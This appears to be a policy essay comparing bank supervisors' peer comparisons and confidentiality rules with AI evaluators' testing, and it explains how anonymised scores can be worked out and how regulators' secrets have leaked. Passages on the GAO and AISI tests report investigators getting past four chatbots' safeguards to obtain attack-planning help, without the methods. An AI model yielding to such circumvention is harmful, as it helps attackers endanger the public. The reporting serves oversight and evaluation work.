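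Supervisors did a great deal of other work besides the comparisons. The Federal Reserve spent over 55,000 hours on the average LISCC firm in 2018, equivalent to roughly 27 people working full time for a year. It spent about 40 hours on the smallest type of bank holding company.

### What research finds

Supervisors' access to a bank would add little if its published accounts already revealed everything about it. *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, by Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, tested this by predicting the Federal Reserve's ratings of bank holding companies from public financial data and comparing the predictions with the actual ratings. Public data explained about 70% of the variation in the ratings. The remaining 30% is a mixture of private information, the examiner's judgement and error.

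Part of the gap between actual and predicted ratings appears to reflect examiners' private information. The gap was 12% to 20% smaller where examiners had less chance to gather such information, because they worked more than 50 miles from the bank, examined it off-site, or supervised a publicly traded company about which outsiders already knew a lot. The ratings also seemed to affect banks. Those rated more harshly than the data predicted later had more capital and lower risk but grew more slowly, while those rated more leniently had more bad loans. The bad loans suggest that leniency often came from misjudgement rather than from inside knowledge that the bank was sound.

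Close supervision may not have to slow a bank's growth. Economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied banks that received more supervisory attention because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district. These banks had less risky loans and steadier earnings than similar banks in other districts, and their growth and profits were no lower.

Beyhaghi and colleagues give the best indirect evidence of what a horizontal review adds to an ordinary examination, which neither study measures. They found that some examiners are persistently tougher than others. An examiner whose past ratings were one grade tougher than predicted on a five-grade scale rated the next bank about a quarter of a grade tougher, after the researchers controlled for the bank and its finances. If one team examines all the banks, differences in toughness between examiners no longer affect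 the comparison.

However, a common team cannot correct a mistake that all supervisors share. Examiners in the study were lenient before crises and strict afterwards, so a horizontal review in good years might rank the banks correctly but still rate all of them too leniently.

### Why banks may not share the results

US law classes what bank supervisors learn as confidential supervisory information (CSI). The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) gives the current definition. CSI is non-public information that falls under Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the government withhold material about bank examinations. It includes anything the Federal Reserve creates or obtains for its supervision, investigation or enforcement relating to a firm, and any information derived from or related to that material. Examples include examination reports,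 supervisory assessments and letters between examiners and a bank.

Any part of a document that contains or would reveal confidential supervisory information (CSI) is itself CSI, whoever holds the document. For example, the part of a bank's board minutes that discusses an examiner's findings is CSI. A bank's ordinary business records are not CSI, although the copies in the Federal Reserve's files are. Since the definition covers derived information, a ranking of banks based on their examinations would also be CSI. The secrecy is meant to encourage banks to tell examiners more than they would if they expected the information to become public.

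Under the 2020 rule, a bank may show CSI to its own staff and directors, and to its outside lawyers and auditors in connection with their services. During the consultation, some commenters asked that banks in the same horizontal review also be allowed to show one another their results. They argued that this would help firms improve their practices and meet supervisors' expectations.

The Board refused for two reasons. First, horizontal findings may include market-sensitive information that competitors could misuse. Second, the feedback is specific to each firm. Examiners look at the same function at every firm but judge it in light of that firm's risks and activities, so another bank might misapply the advice. In the deposit example, a bank with nervous corporate customers could learn that examiners had accepted Bank E's 3% and wrongly adopt it.

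The danger of misuse is the more persuasive reason for keeping one firm's results from another. A supervisor could address misunderstanding by explaining the context, but a competitor that understands a rival's weakness is better able to exploit it. The Federal Reserve does allow sharing between firms where this danger is smaller. Supervisors review large loans held jointly by several banks and send the results to every regulated lender with a share. Those lenders learn about their own exposure rather than a rival's secrets.

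Another commenter asked the Board to publish anonymised feedback from horizontal reviews. The Board pointed to its published guidance and its twice-yearly report on supervision, which includes themes and findings from these reviews. Themes help the whole industry with shared problems, but a bank cannot learn from them how it compares with its peers. When a review covers very few banks, even an anonymous theme could reveal which bank it describes.

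The Federal Reserve has since moved partway towards the banks' request. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told supervisory staff to disclose the results of horizontal reviews confidentially to the banks involved, "including comparisons across the in-scope institutions". The Board could still control what a bank learned, which it could not have done if banks had shared their own letters. The instruction did not settle whether the comparison should name the other banks. In a group of four or five, leaving out the names might not hide the banks' identities for long.

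Other bank supervisors have proposed looser rules. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a plan to let banks disclose CSI in more circumstances without first asking permission. *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues* (Meyerson and Allexon, 2026) lists trade associations among the possible recipients. An association that collected findings from many of its members could build its own comparison, outside the supervisor's control.

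### The case against horizontal reviews

The most influential critic of horizontal reviews is Michelle Bowman, a former banker who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025. In *Taking a Fresh Look at Supervision and Regulation*, Bowman (2025) accepted that these reviews can help examiners understand the range of practices in the industry. But she argued that they had turned into "grading on a curve", in which examiners rank the firms and assume that a bank with a simpler approach than its peers is falling short. She thinks examiners should ask only whether a bank's approach meets the legal and supervisory standards for a firm of its kind.

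She also thought that a series of such reviews could create an unwritten rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect. If examiners tell a dozen banks that they should follow the best bank's practice, that practice becomes a requirement without public notice or comment. Banks would also find the requirement hard to challenge, because the comparison behind it is secret.

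This is a good argument against using the ranking as the standard, but a weaker one against making the comparison. Supervisors can publish what they expect and use the comparison to find firms that deserve a closer look. The Federal Reserve has chosen something close to this. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) kept the 2025 instruction to judge banks against supervisory expectations, not their peers' best practice. But written expectations take time, and when a risk is new, other firms' practices may be the only guide examiners have.

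A related objection is that peer comparison makes banks alike. If Bank E learns that its competitors assume 8% to 11%, it might raise its own figure to 9% to avoid an argument, although its customers have not changed. If all five banks come to rely on the same wrong assumption, they will all run short of cash in the same crisis. Supervisors who see every bank's figures are well placed to notice when those figures have become too similar. But if they compare banks only with one another, they cannot tell when all of the banks are wrong.

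An ordinary assumption about deposit withdrawals can be very wrong. When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits. That is far more than any bank in the example expects to lose in a month.

SVB's collapse also raised the question of what this supervision had achieved. In September 2026 Bowman announced the first findings of an independent review by Starling Advisory Group. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed. SVB had lost money on its securities, depended heavily on uninsured deposits, and was not ready to borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability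 in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports that, according to Bowman, none of the 54 findings supervisors had issued to the bank since 2019 addressed those core financial risks.

The supervisors mostly had the information they needed, so these facts do not show that horizontal reviews failed. The review blamed the delay partly on staff who thought it safer not to act until they were certain, and partly on confusion about who had the authority to decide. SVB was also never in the LISCC programme, and in 2018 the Federal Reserve made no on-site horizontal examinations of regional banks, the group to which SVB then belonged. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of rewriting history and had objected to Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, a previous holder of Bowman's post. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman announced the findings.

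The lesson about authority does apply to horizontal reviews, because they depend on committees to keep judgements consistent. Bowman blames the committees for much of the delay. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that in October 2026 she said they had become "a source for plausible deniability". She plans to put five regional leaders in charge of all the Federal Reserve's supervision. But the committees also protected against capture, and a single leader could be easier for a bank to influence.

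Bowman's critics think examiners are now more likely to be too soft than too slow. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported in January 2026 that some examiners had taken her policies to mean that they should go easy on banks. People familiar with the division said supervisors had sidelined several examiners after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, warned that staff would learn that pushing banks harder damages their careers.

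For now the Federal Reserve has kept horizontal reviews but made them rarer. Since October 2025, each review has required a senior official to decide that its benefits outweigh its costs. Smaller reviews have replaced the annual reviews of nearly all the large banks below the top tier. These group firms by size, complexity, business model and risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* of June 2026. Grouping similar banks answers Bowman's complaint about unfair comparison, but it also gives supervisors fewer firms to compare when judging whether a weakness is common across the industry.

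### Bank supervisors and AI evaluators compared

An AI evaluator that compares developers does something very similar to a horizontal review, but its legal position and resources are very different.

| | Federal Reserve | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Banks must submit to examination | Developers give access voluntarily |
| Number of firms | 8 in the top tier, 33 in the next | Five developers under agreement with CAISI by May 2026 |
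| Agreed measures | Capital and liquidity ratios set by regulation | Tests that each institute designs or selects |
| Secrecy | A specific legal category, CSI | Agreements with developers and general secrecy law |
| Presence at the firm | Standing teams of examiners | Mostly remote access for a limited time |
| Ability to act | Binding findings, ratings and enforcement | Advice to developers and government |

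**Power to compel.** A bank with poor controls cannot decline a review, so the supervisor's comparison doesn't have the kind of gaps that AISI's has. Compulsion also makes the supervisor more independent. The Board could refuse the banks' request in 2020 without worrying that they would withdraw. If several developers made the same request of AISI, it would have to consider whether it might lose early access to their next models by refusing. The European Commission's powers over AI developers are closer to a bank supervisor's.

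The analogy is closest in the number of firms. Eight American banks make up the top tier, and five or six companies lead in AI. Both groups are small enough that one firm can greatly affect the result and its competitors can guess which firm an unnamed example describes.

A capital ratio has a legal definition, and a bank's accountants, auditors and examiners all know how to calculate it. Even in banking, supervisors agree less about how to judge the quality of management. Bowman noted that the Federal Reserve rated two-thirds of the largest institutions unsatisfactory in the first half of 2024, although most of them met all its expectations for capital and liquidity. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve changed its definition of a "well-managed" firm, which raised the share of large firms that qualified.

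Evaluating an AI model is more like judging a bank's management than measuring its capital ratio. AISI's estimate of progress in cyber skills changed sharply within three months, and no regulation sets an acceptable score. Bowman's complaint about grading on a curve would therefore apply more strongly to AI, where evaluators often have little to compare a model with except other models and human experts. AI evaluators do have one advantage over bank examiners, because they can run the model, attack its safeguards and repeat the test, whereas examiners cannot start a bank run as a test.

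The secrecy rules for confidential supervisory information cover both what a bank hands over and what the supervisor works out from it, including comparisons with other banks. AI evaluators have no equivalent category of protected information. The US Freedom of Information Act protects confidential commercial information that a company gives the government, but that protection applies less clearly to a ranking that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation produces itself. Classification can protect the most dangerous results, though it exists to guard national security, not a developer's commercial position.

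Classifying information as CSI does not by itself keep it safe. Bank examiners have leaked CSI, and supervisors have also had to protect it from theft. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reported that the federal bank agencies would limit how they send and store the most sensitive material, read some of it at the bank instead, and tell banks within 72 hours if their data was compromised.

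Examiners who spend all year at a bank see how its managers make decisions, and the research on ratings suggests that being nearby helps them learn things public data do not show. AI institutes mostly test models remotely, so they are more like off-site examiners.

Examiners who work inside a firm may adopt its point of view, and some will hope for a job there. GAO found that the Federal Reserve did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to manage moves between supervisor and industry. Some staff at an AI institute will also hope for jobs at the developers they test, even if they don't work on site, because developers pay more and need the same skills.

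A bank must fix the problems the Federal Reserve identifies in a formal finding, or it can face a poor rating or an enforcement action. For years, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's annual capital plan because of poor planning alone, and an objection restricted the bank's payments to shareholders. It dropped that type of objection for most firms in 2019. Guynn and Williams have since limited formal findings about safety to deficiencies that have caused significant harm to the bank's finances or would create a significant probability of such harm if left alone.

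AISI and CAISI have no such tools, and developers are free to ignore their advice. A comparison may still have some influence, since a company that learns its safeguards are the weakest of five has reason to improve them before its competitors or the public find out. SVB's supervisors had far stronger powers and a year's warning but still did not act in time, partly because nobody was sure who had the authority. Timely action is even harder to secure for an institute that can only advise, because the decision to act lies with the company or another part of government.

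## What averages and anonymous results reveal when there are few developers

An evaluator that wants to publish its findings without exposing any one company can combine several developers' scores into an average, a maximum or a trend, or it can publish separate scores without names. Both methods work well for large groups. A city's average income, for example, gives nobody a useful clue to a neighbour's pay. But only five or six companies lead in AI, and each already knows its own score, which helps it infer the others.

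### What four labs can work out

Suppose an evaluator gives four labs' models the same test of hacking ability. Lab A's model scores 72, B's 64, C's 61 and D's 47. The evaluator tells each lab its own score and publishes only the mean, 61.

B can multiply the mean by four to get the total, 244, and subtract its own score of 64. The other three labs' scores add up to the remaining 180, so B learns that they average 60. The public cannot do this, because it has no score to subtract.

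If the evaluator also publishes the maximum, 72, B learns that it is 8 points behind the leader. A recognises its own score and learns that no other lab scored higher. B, C and D can each subtract 72 as well as their own score and get an average for the remaining two labs.

| Lab | Own score | Average of the other three | Points behind the leader | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 57.3 | 0 | – |
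| B | 64 | 60 | 8 | 54 |
| C | 61 | 61 | 11 | 55.5 |
| D | 47 | 65.7 | 25 | 62.5 |

These sums do not show which rival has which score. B cannot be sure that it is second, because the other two labs would also average 54 if they had scored 68 and 40. If the evaluator also published the minimum, 47, B could subtract 72, 47 and its own 64 from 244 and find that the remaining lab scored 61. B would then know all four scores and that it was second.

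Labs can also reveal one another's scores. If A, B and C each announce their result on the test, anyone can subtract the three from the total of 244 to get D's score, 47, even though D has published nothing and has the most reason to keep its score private.

### Differencing

Differencing means working out one developer's hidden result by subtracting known results, or an earlier total, from a published total. The public can do this if an evaluator publishes the same average twice, once with that developer and once without.

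A fifth lab, E, joins the test, and the evaluator announces that the mean has risen from 61 to 63. Four labs with a mean of 61 have a total of 244, and five with a mean of 63 have a total of 315, so E scored 71, one point behind the leader. Outsiders can do this calculation, but it assumes that the other four scores have not changed. If A had released a better model and gained 4 points, E's real score would be 67.

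Frequent updates to an average make it easier to work out how much one lab's score changed. If an evaluator publishes a new mean each time a lab releases a model, only one score has changed since the last edition. When the mean of four labs' scores rises from 61 to 62, readers can then tell that the lab with the new model gained 4 points. With less frequent updates, the average will often reflect more than one new score, because new models come out every few months.

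Rounding both means to whole numbers would have helped a little, because readers could then tell only that E scored between 66.5 and 75.5. Rounding to the nearest five would hide E's score much better, since it could be anything above 62.5. However, the published means would then be 60 and 65, showing a rise of 5 points when the real rise was 2.

### Rules for industries with few firms

Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau have long dealt with this problem. They collect confidential figures from businesses and publish totals for each industry, and some industries have only three or four firms. Before publishing a total, they check whether it would reveal any one firm's figure.

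The simplest check is a minimum number of contributing firms, often three. If only two firms contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly.

A minimum count is not enough to hide a firm's figure when that firm is much bigger than the rest. Suppose the four labs also report their annual sales, and A sold $900 million, B $50 million, C $30 million and D $20 million. The $1,000 million total covers four firms, so it meets the minimum count. But B can subtract its own $50 million and conclude that A sold at most $950 million, which is within 6% of the true figure. Under a dominance rule, an agency withholds the total if the largest firm, or the largest few, account for more than a set share of it.

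The p-percent rule limits how accurate B's estimate can be. The second-largest firm can make the best estimate of the largest firm's figure, because it has the most to subtract from the total. Its estimate is too high by the combined figure of all the smaller firms. The agency therefore subtracts the two largest firms' figures from the total and withholds the total if the remainder is less than p percent of the largest firm's figure. With p set at 10, the agency would withhold the sales total, because C and D sold $50 million between them and 10% of A's sales is $90 million.

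| Check | Sales (900, 50, 30, 20) | Test scores (72, 64, 61, 47) |
|---|---|---|
| At least three firms | Publish | Publish |
| Largest firm has no more than 75% | Withhold (90%) | Publish (30%) |
| p-percent rule, with p at 10 | Withhold (50 is less than 90) | Publish (108 is more than 7.2) |

The total of the test scores passes every check. C and D scored 108 between them, which is 150% of A's score, so the total would pass at any value of p up to 150. From the total alone, B can conclude only that A scored at most 180, which tells B nothing new because the test is marked out of 100.

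These rules protect less than they appear to, because agencies designed them for quantities such as sales, which vary enormously between firms. Leading models' scores are often close together, so their total will nearly always pass if at least three labs take part. A lab is also more interested in whether it is ahead than in estimating a rival's score to within 10%, and lab B learned from the mean that it was 4 points above its rivals' average.

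The p-percent rule does not protect a maximum. A total combines A's figure with the other labs' figures, but the maximum of 72 is A's score alone, so it would fail any minimum count of contributors. E's score of 71 also comes from only one lab. Each mean passes the rule separately, but the difference between their totals is a single lab's score. Agencies therefore also check what readers could work out by subtracting one published total from another, and they sometimes withhold a harmless figure to protect a sensitive one.

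A dispute over a US Air Force contract shows that people who release totals can underestimate what others can learn from them. Crowell & Moring's *Two Wrongs Don't Make A Right* (2026) describes how the Air Force accidentally sent one bidder for a $1.8 billion services contract a slide with every bidder's total cost, then sent the same information to the other bidders to make the competition fair. The Air Force argued that the totals were of no competitive use without labour rates, fees and other details. GAO, which rules on contract disputes, disagreed, noting that the Air Force's own statisticians had worked out various cost elements from the totals. One bidder had cut its price by $72 million after seeing the slide, though it told the Air Force that it could not quantify the slide's influence.

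### Release dates

Companies announce the release dates of their models, so readers can easily match unnamed scores to labs if a chart plots them by release date. If only one lab released a model in June, the June score is that lab's.

A line tracking the best result so far, like the ones AISI draws, can also reveal individual scores, depending on the order of release. If D released its model in January, C in March, B in June and A in September, the line would rise from 47 to 61, 64 and 72. Anyone who knew the release dates could then work out all four scores. If A had released first, the line would have stayed at 72 and hidden the other three. New models from the leading companies tend to beat older ones, so real charts are closer to the first case.

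### How AISI presents unnamed models

AISI left models and companies unlabelled in its Trends Report, which makes the report a good test of anonymous publication. Most of its progress charts plot models by release date. On one of them, AISI noted that a model first completed an expert-level cyber task in the second quarter of 2025. The flagship models of that spring included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the list of candidates is short. For some models, AISI tested a later version but still used the original release date, which is the date readers can look up.

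AISI revealed more in its chart of how well models resist attack. It labelled the companies Provider A to Provider F and plotted each model by its score on GPQA, a public benchmark of difficult science questions. Developers often publish their own GPQA scores, so a reader can look for a model with a matching score. All of a company's models share a label, so a reader who identifies one of Provider C's models knows which company made the rest. A match would be uncertain where several models have similar scores, or where AISI's measurement differs from the developer's. But other sources might help to confirm it, because AISI took the attack data from a public competition and referred readers to a joint paper with the security firm Gray Swan AI for more of the results.

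The companies can work out more than outside readers, because AISI gives them feedback on their own models. In one chart, AISI compared how long its experts needed to break the safeguards of two recent models from different providers, and one took ten times as long as the other. If either company knows how long its own model lasted, it can work out the other's result and lacks only the other company's name. In AISI's other comparison, one model's safeguards took ten minutes to break and the other's took over seven hours. AISI said the two models were released six months apart, which rules out most pairs.

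AISI did make it harder to combine these clues. It seems to have restarted its labels in each chart, so readers cannot assume that Model A in one chart is Model A in the next. The models in the charts were also already public, so competitors could not use them to learn about products still in development. And AISI promised only that it would not label companies or set out to compare them, not that nobody could identify them.

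### The GAO report on four chatbots

In a report released on 18 November 2026, GAO named the products it had tested but did not say which product gave which result. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how criminals or terrorists could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to see whether the products would help plan an attack.

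The investigators chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. GAO reported the results under the names Platform A to Platform D. It also assigned the letters at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a blog post based on GAO's summary page. Four platforms can be matched to four letters in 24 ways, and random assignment gives readers no reason to prefer any of them. If GAO had used alphabetical order, readers could have identified each platform from its letter.

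Anonymity did not hide the main finding about any of the companies. Investigators got around the safeguards of all four platforms and obtained information that could help an attacker, in under 12 hours each. Because GAO named the four and reported the same result for all of them, readers know the result for each. AISI's finding that it could break the safeguards of every system it had tested also reveals the result for any company whose models it tested. In the four-lab example, a statement that no lab scored above 75 would show that each lab scored 75 or lower.

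Leaving out the names hides which platform gave which result only where the results differ, such as whether a platform suggested attacking the grid with a drone or with firearms. Even then, a company with records of the investigators' requests could recognise its own platform. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. A company that knows which letter stands for its own platform has only six possible ways to match the other three letters to platforms.

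FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Kevin Walsh of GAO on the agency's discussions with one unnamed company about more than 300 prompts. That number suggests the company was OpenAI, which had 325, but neither outlet makes the connection and another company could have had a similar total. Even if the company was OpenAI, this does not reveal OpenAI's letter.

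Two other details together narrow the possibilities. IBTimes UK reported that one platform suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended, and that two others removed parts of the chat histories. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that both platforms in the grid scenario removed information afterwards. If these are the same two platforms, the one that suspended the account must have been in the bombing scenario. A reader who knew how each company enforces its rules on users could then rule out some of the 24 matches, although GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

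Someone who matched all four letters to the platforms would still learn very little about which platform is safest. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. Two of the platforms also had a different task from the other two. AISI ran the same tests on many models, so a competitor would learn much more by identifying a company in AISI's charts.

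### What withholding costs

Leaving out names hides the results better from the public than from rival companies. A company knows its own score and can subtract it, and it probably follows its competitors' releases closely. A school or hospital choosing an AI product has neither advantage, and could not tell from AISI's charts which products had the weak safeguards.

Leaving out names also weakens the incentive to improve, because companies get no public credit for spending heavily on defences and no public blame for not doing so. The UK government said it was publishing the Trends Report to strengthen transparency, build trust and improve public understanding, and naming the companies would have served those aims better.

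GAO also casts suspicion on all four companies for whatever the worst of them did, because it named the companies without saying which results belonged to each. American bank supervisors avoided this problem in 2009 by publishing stress test results for each firm.

When results are anonymous, researchers cannot check or explain them. They could not use AISI's charts to study whether a particular training method produces stronger safeguards without first working out which model is which. The problem is worse when an evaluator also withholds its methods. GAO did not publish its prompts because it feared that others would repeat the experiments. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT wrote from what the investigators added, and outsiders cannot check this without the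 transcripts. GAO did disclose which versions it tested. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

Evaluators still have good reasons to withhold some names. If AISI had named the model whose safeguards its experts broke in ten minutes with a publicly known trick, it would have told criminals which product to use. If GAO had named the four platforms, readers might have ranked them on evidence that could not support a ranking. These reasons do not apply equally to every result. For example, an evaluator could name the companies in a chart of general scientific knowledge without revealing whose safeguards are the weakest.

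Averages can also leave out what matters most. The four labs' mean of 61 does not show that one model scored 72, and a government preparing for cyber-attacks needs to know about the most capable model available. The maximum is therefore the most useful single figure for public safety, but unlike the mean, it is one company's score.

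## How pooled regulatory knowledge has leaked

A leak occurs when somebody takes or passes on information without authorisation from its holder. If rivals work out a developer's score from a published average, that is not a leak, because the evaluator chose to publish the average. The Federal Reserve's release of large parts of its supervisory record on Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed was not a leak either, because the Fed owned the record and decided to disclose it.

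Governments have tested rival companies' AI models only since late 2023, so most of the evidence on leaks comes from older regulators that hold secrets about many competing firms. In six American cases, information escaped from these regulators in four ways: hackers broke in, an insider used it to make money, staff took it to a firm the regulator oversees, or somebody gave it to a journalist.

The cases also help show how much pooling adds to the damage. Hackers can break into a regulator that oversees only one company, and its staff can be dishonest too. But a regulator with files on many firms may lose more in a single theft or give a dishonest employee more chances to profit. It may also lose comparisons that no single firm's file contains.

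### Hackers in a bank regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, oversaw 1,010 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), and the banks among them held $16.7 trillion, or 67% of all US bank assets.

The hackers got in through a service account, which software uses to run routine tasks. The account had administrator privileges, so it could open the mailboxes of OCC staff. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025) reported in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* that the hackers had access to about 103 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails, going back to May 2023. The mailboxes belonged to senior deputy comptrollers, international banking supervisors and other staff.

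The OCC did not notice the break-in for about 21 months. On 11 February 2025 a Microsoft security team warned it that the account was behaving strangely, and traced the logins to a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. The OCC confirmed the break-in and shut the account down the next day.

The agency took longer to understand what it had lost. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported that the breach involved "a limited number" of email accounts and that there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident because the emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any internal warnings that the agency had missed.

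Many of the banks first heard of the breach from the press, according to S&P Global. Hood wrote to their chief executives on 14 April that the OCC knew which messages the hackers had opened but was still working out what was in them. The OCC offered to send the banks a list of the email domains involved, so that they could check what they had sent to it during those months. It was also searching the dark web for the stolen material.

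Nobody had publicly identified the hackers when the news broke, so nobody could be punished, but the OCC lost trust. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported that two of the largest American banks had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Banks cannot refuse an examination, but they can slow it by restricting how they share information.

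Pooling made this loss much larger. To get the same information from the banks, a hacker would have had to break into them one by one, and no bank would have held the supervisors' opinions of the others. The emails did not rank the banks, though, so someone would have had to read a great many of them to work out which banks were weakest.

A simple calculation shows how pooling does and doesn't change the risk of a leak. Suppose one institute holds test results for five AI labs and has a 3% chance each year of losing all of them to hackers. Now suppose instead that five separate bodies each hold one lab's results, and each independently runs the same 3% risk.

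| | One institute | Five separate bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 3% | 14% |
| Average number of labs exposed per year | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance that all five labs are exposed in the same year | 3% | About 1 in 41 million |

The average number of labs exposed is the same, and the single institute has fewer breaches. But each of its breaches exposes every lab, which gives a thief all the results needed for the full ranking. In practice the five bodies' risks would not be independent, since they might use the same email provider with the same weak settings, and a determined hacker would try them all. A single institute is also a more tempting target, though it can afford better security than five small ones.

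### An examiner who traded on his banks

Robert Brian Thompson was an examiner and senior manager at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. His team supervised 18 US firms with at least $100 billion in assets each, according to Virginia Business' *Ex-Richmond Fed examiner pleads guilty to insider trading* (2024). Banking Dive reported that he had access to stress-test results and banks' unannounced earnings.

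From October 2020 to February 2024, he used this access to make 69 trades in seven listed financial companies, for a profit of about $771,678, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Manager of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond Pleads Guilty*. The Richmond Fed required him to declare every year whether he owned bank shares, and from 2020 to 2024 he declared that he owned none.

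Most of the money came from trades involving two banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, sued Thompson over these trades in a separate civil case. The SEC (2025) alleged that in October 2023 he saw one bank's good results early and bought $678,000 of its shares hours before the announcement. It also alleged that in January 2024 he learned another bank was about to report unexpected loan losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that two days before the report he bought thousands of put options, which gain value when a share price falls. The SEC put his profit from these trades at $584,873, about three-quarters of the total. The banks were New York Community Bancorp and Capital One, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges former employee of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond*.

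The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators caught him. He pleaded guilty in November 2024 to insider trading and making false statements, and received 24 months in prison. He also had to forfeit his profits, which the court counted towards the SEC's claim.

His position as a regulator added little to the recommended sentence, which US guidelines base partly on points for the features of a crime. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), the two sides agreed on 14 points for the amount of money involved and two for abusing a position of trust. At the hearing, according to WTVR's *'How big is your house?' Judge asks while sentencing ex-Fed worker* (2025), the court considered whether a public regulator deserved a harsher punishment than other first-time offenders.

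Thompson benefited from seeing so many banks' figures, even though he did not need to compare them. Suppose each bank independently has a 5% chance in any quarter of a surprise big enough to trade on. An examiner who sees one bank's figures would see such a surprise about once every five years. An examiner who sees 18 banks' figures would have a 60% chance of seeing at least one each quarter, and so could ignore the doubtful cases and wait for the obvious ones.

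### A chemist who traded on drug decisions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its decisions can greatly change the value of a small company with only one promising drug, so investors would pay a great deal to know them early. Cheng Yi Liang had worked since 1996 as a chemist in the FDA office that assesses the quality of new drugs. The job gave him access to the agency's password-protected internal system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of his guilty plea.

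An FDA chemist traded on confidential information about drug approvals from July 2006 to March 2011. BioSpace's *Former FDA Chemist Gets 5 Years for Insider Trading* reports that he bought and sold shares in more than two dozen companies, making profits and avoiding losses that totaled just over $3.77 million.

The FDA also required financial disclosures, and Liang left almost $4 million in profits off his forms. After his arrest, prosecutors alleged a $2.27 million scheme in the U.S. Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information*. That figure later rose to $3.7 million, all of which the court ordered him to forfeit. Prosecutors dropped the charges against his son. In March 2012, a judge sentenced Liang to five years in prison and three years of supervised release for securities fraud and false statements (U.S. Department of Justice, 2012).

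Like Thompson, Liang gained from the number of companies the regulator oversaw. He had no use for a ranking, because each drug decision was valuable on its own. An employee of one drug company might see one or two such decisions in five years, whereas Liang had inside information on more than two dozen companies.

Both men got past the same safeguard by lying when their employers asked about their investments. A disclosure form can help honest employees avoid unintentional conflicts of interest, but catching a lie requires checking the answers against brokerage records.

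### Inspection plans that reached KPMG

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the work of the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Each year it picks a sample of a firm's audits and looks for mistakes. If a firm knew in advance which audits the PCAOB would pick, it could tidy up only those.

KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, had reason to want that knowledge. Nearly half of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2013 had deficiencies, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*. KPMG then recruited Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor. The SEC alleged that before he left in 2015, he downloaded confidential material he thought might help him in his new job.

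Sweet told his superiors at KPMG what he had. According to the SEC, two of them encouraged him to share it with colleagues and an outside contractor. The material included the PCAOB's criteria for choosing audits and the subjects its inspectors planned to focus on. SEC Actions' *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC* reports that one partner used the PCAOB's comments from the inspection of a Spanish bank to pitch for another bank's business.

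Sweet's files would soon have gone out of date, but Cynthia Holder, a friend who still inspected for his old employer, the PCAOB, kept giving him information until she also joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB employee, then leaked planned inspections to Holder while he was looking for a job at KPMG. International Tax Review's *KPMG US settles PCAOB case for $50 million* reports that the SEC described some of what he sent as "grocery lists".

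Once KPMG's staff had the list of audits the PCAOB would inspect in 2016, they reviewed the working papers for those audits and revised some of them, although KPMG had already issued its opinions on the companies' accounts. The SEC found that this substantially improved KPMG's inspection results that year. The results therefore overstated how much KPMG's auditing had improved, because part of the gain came from knowing which audits would be inspected.

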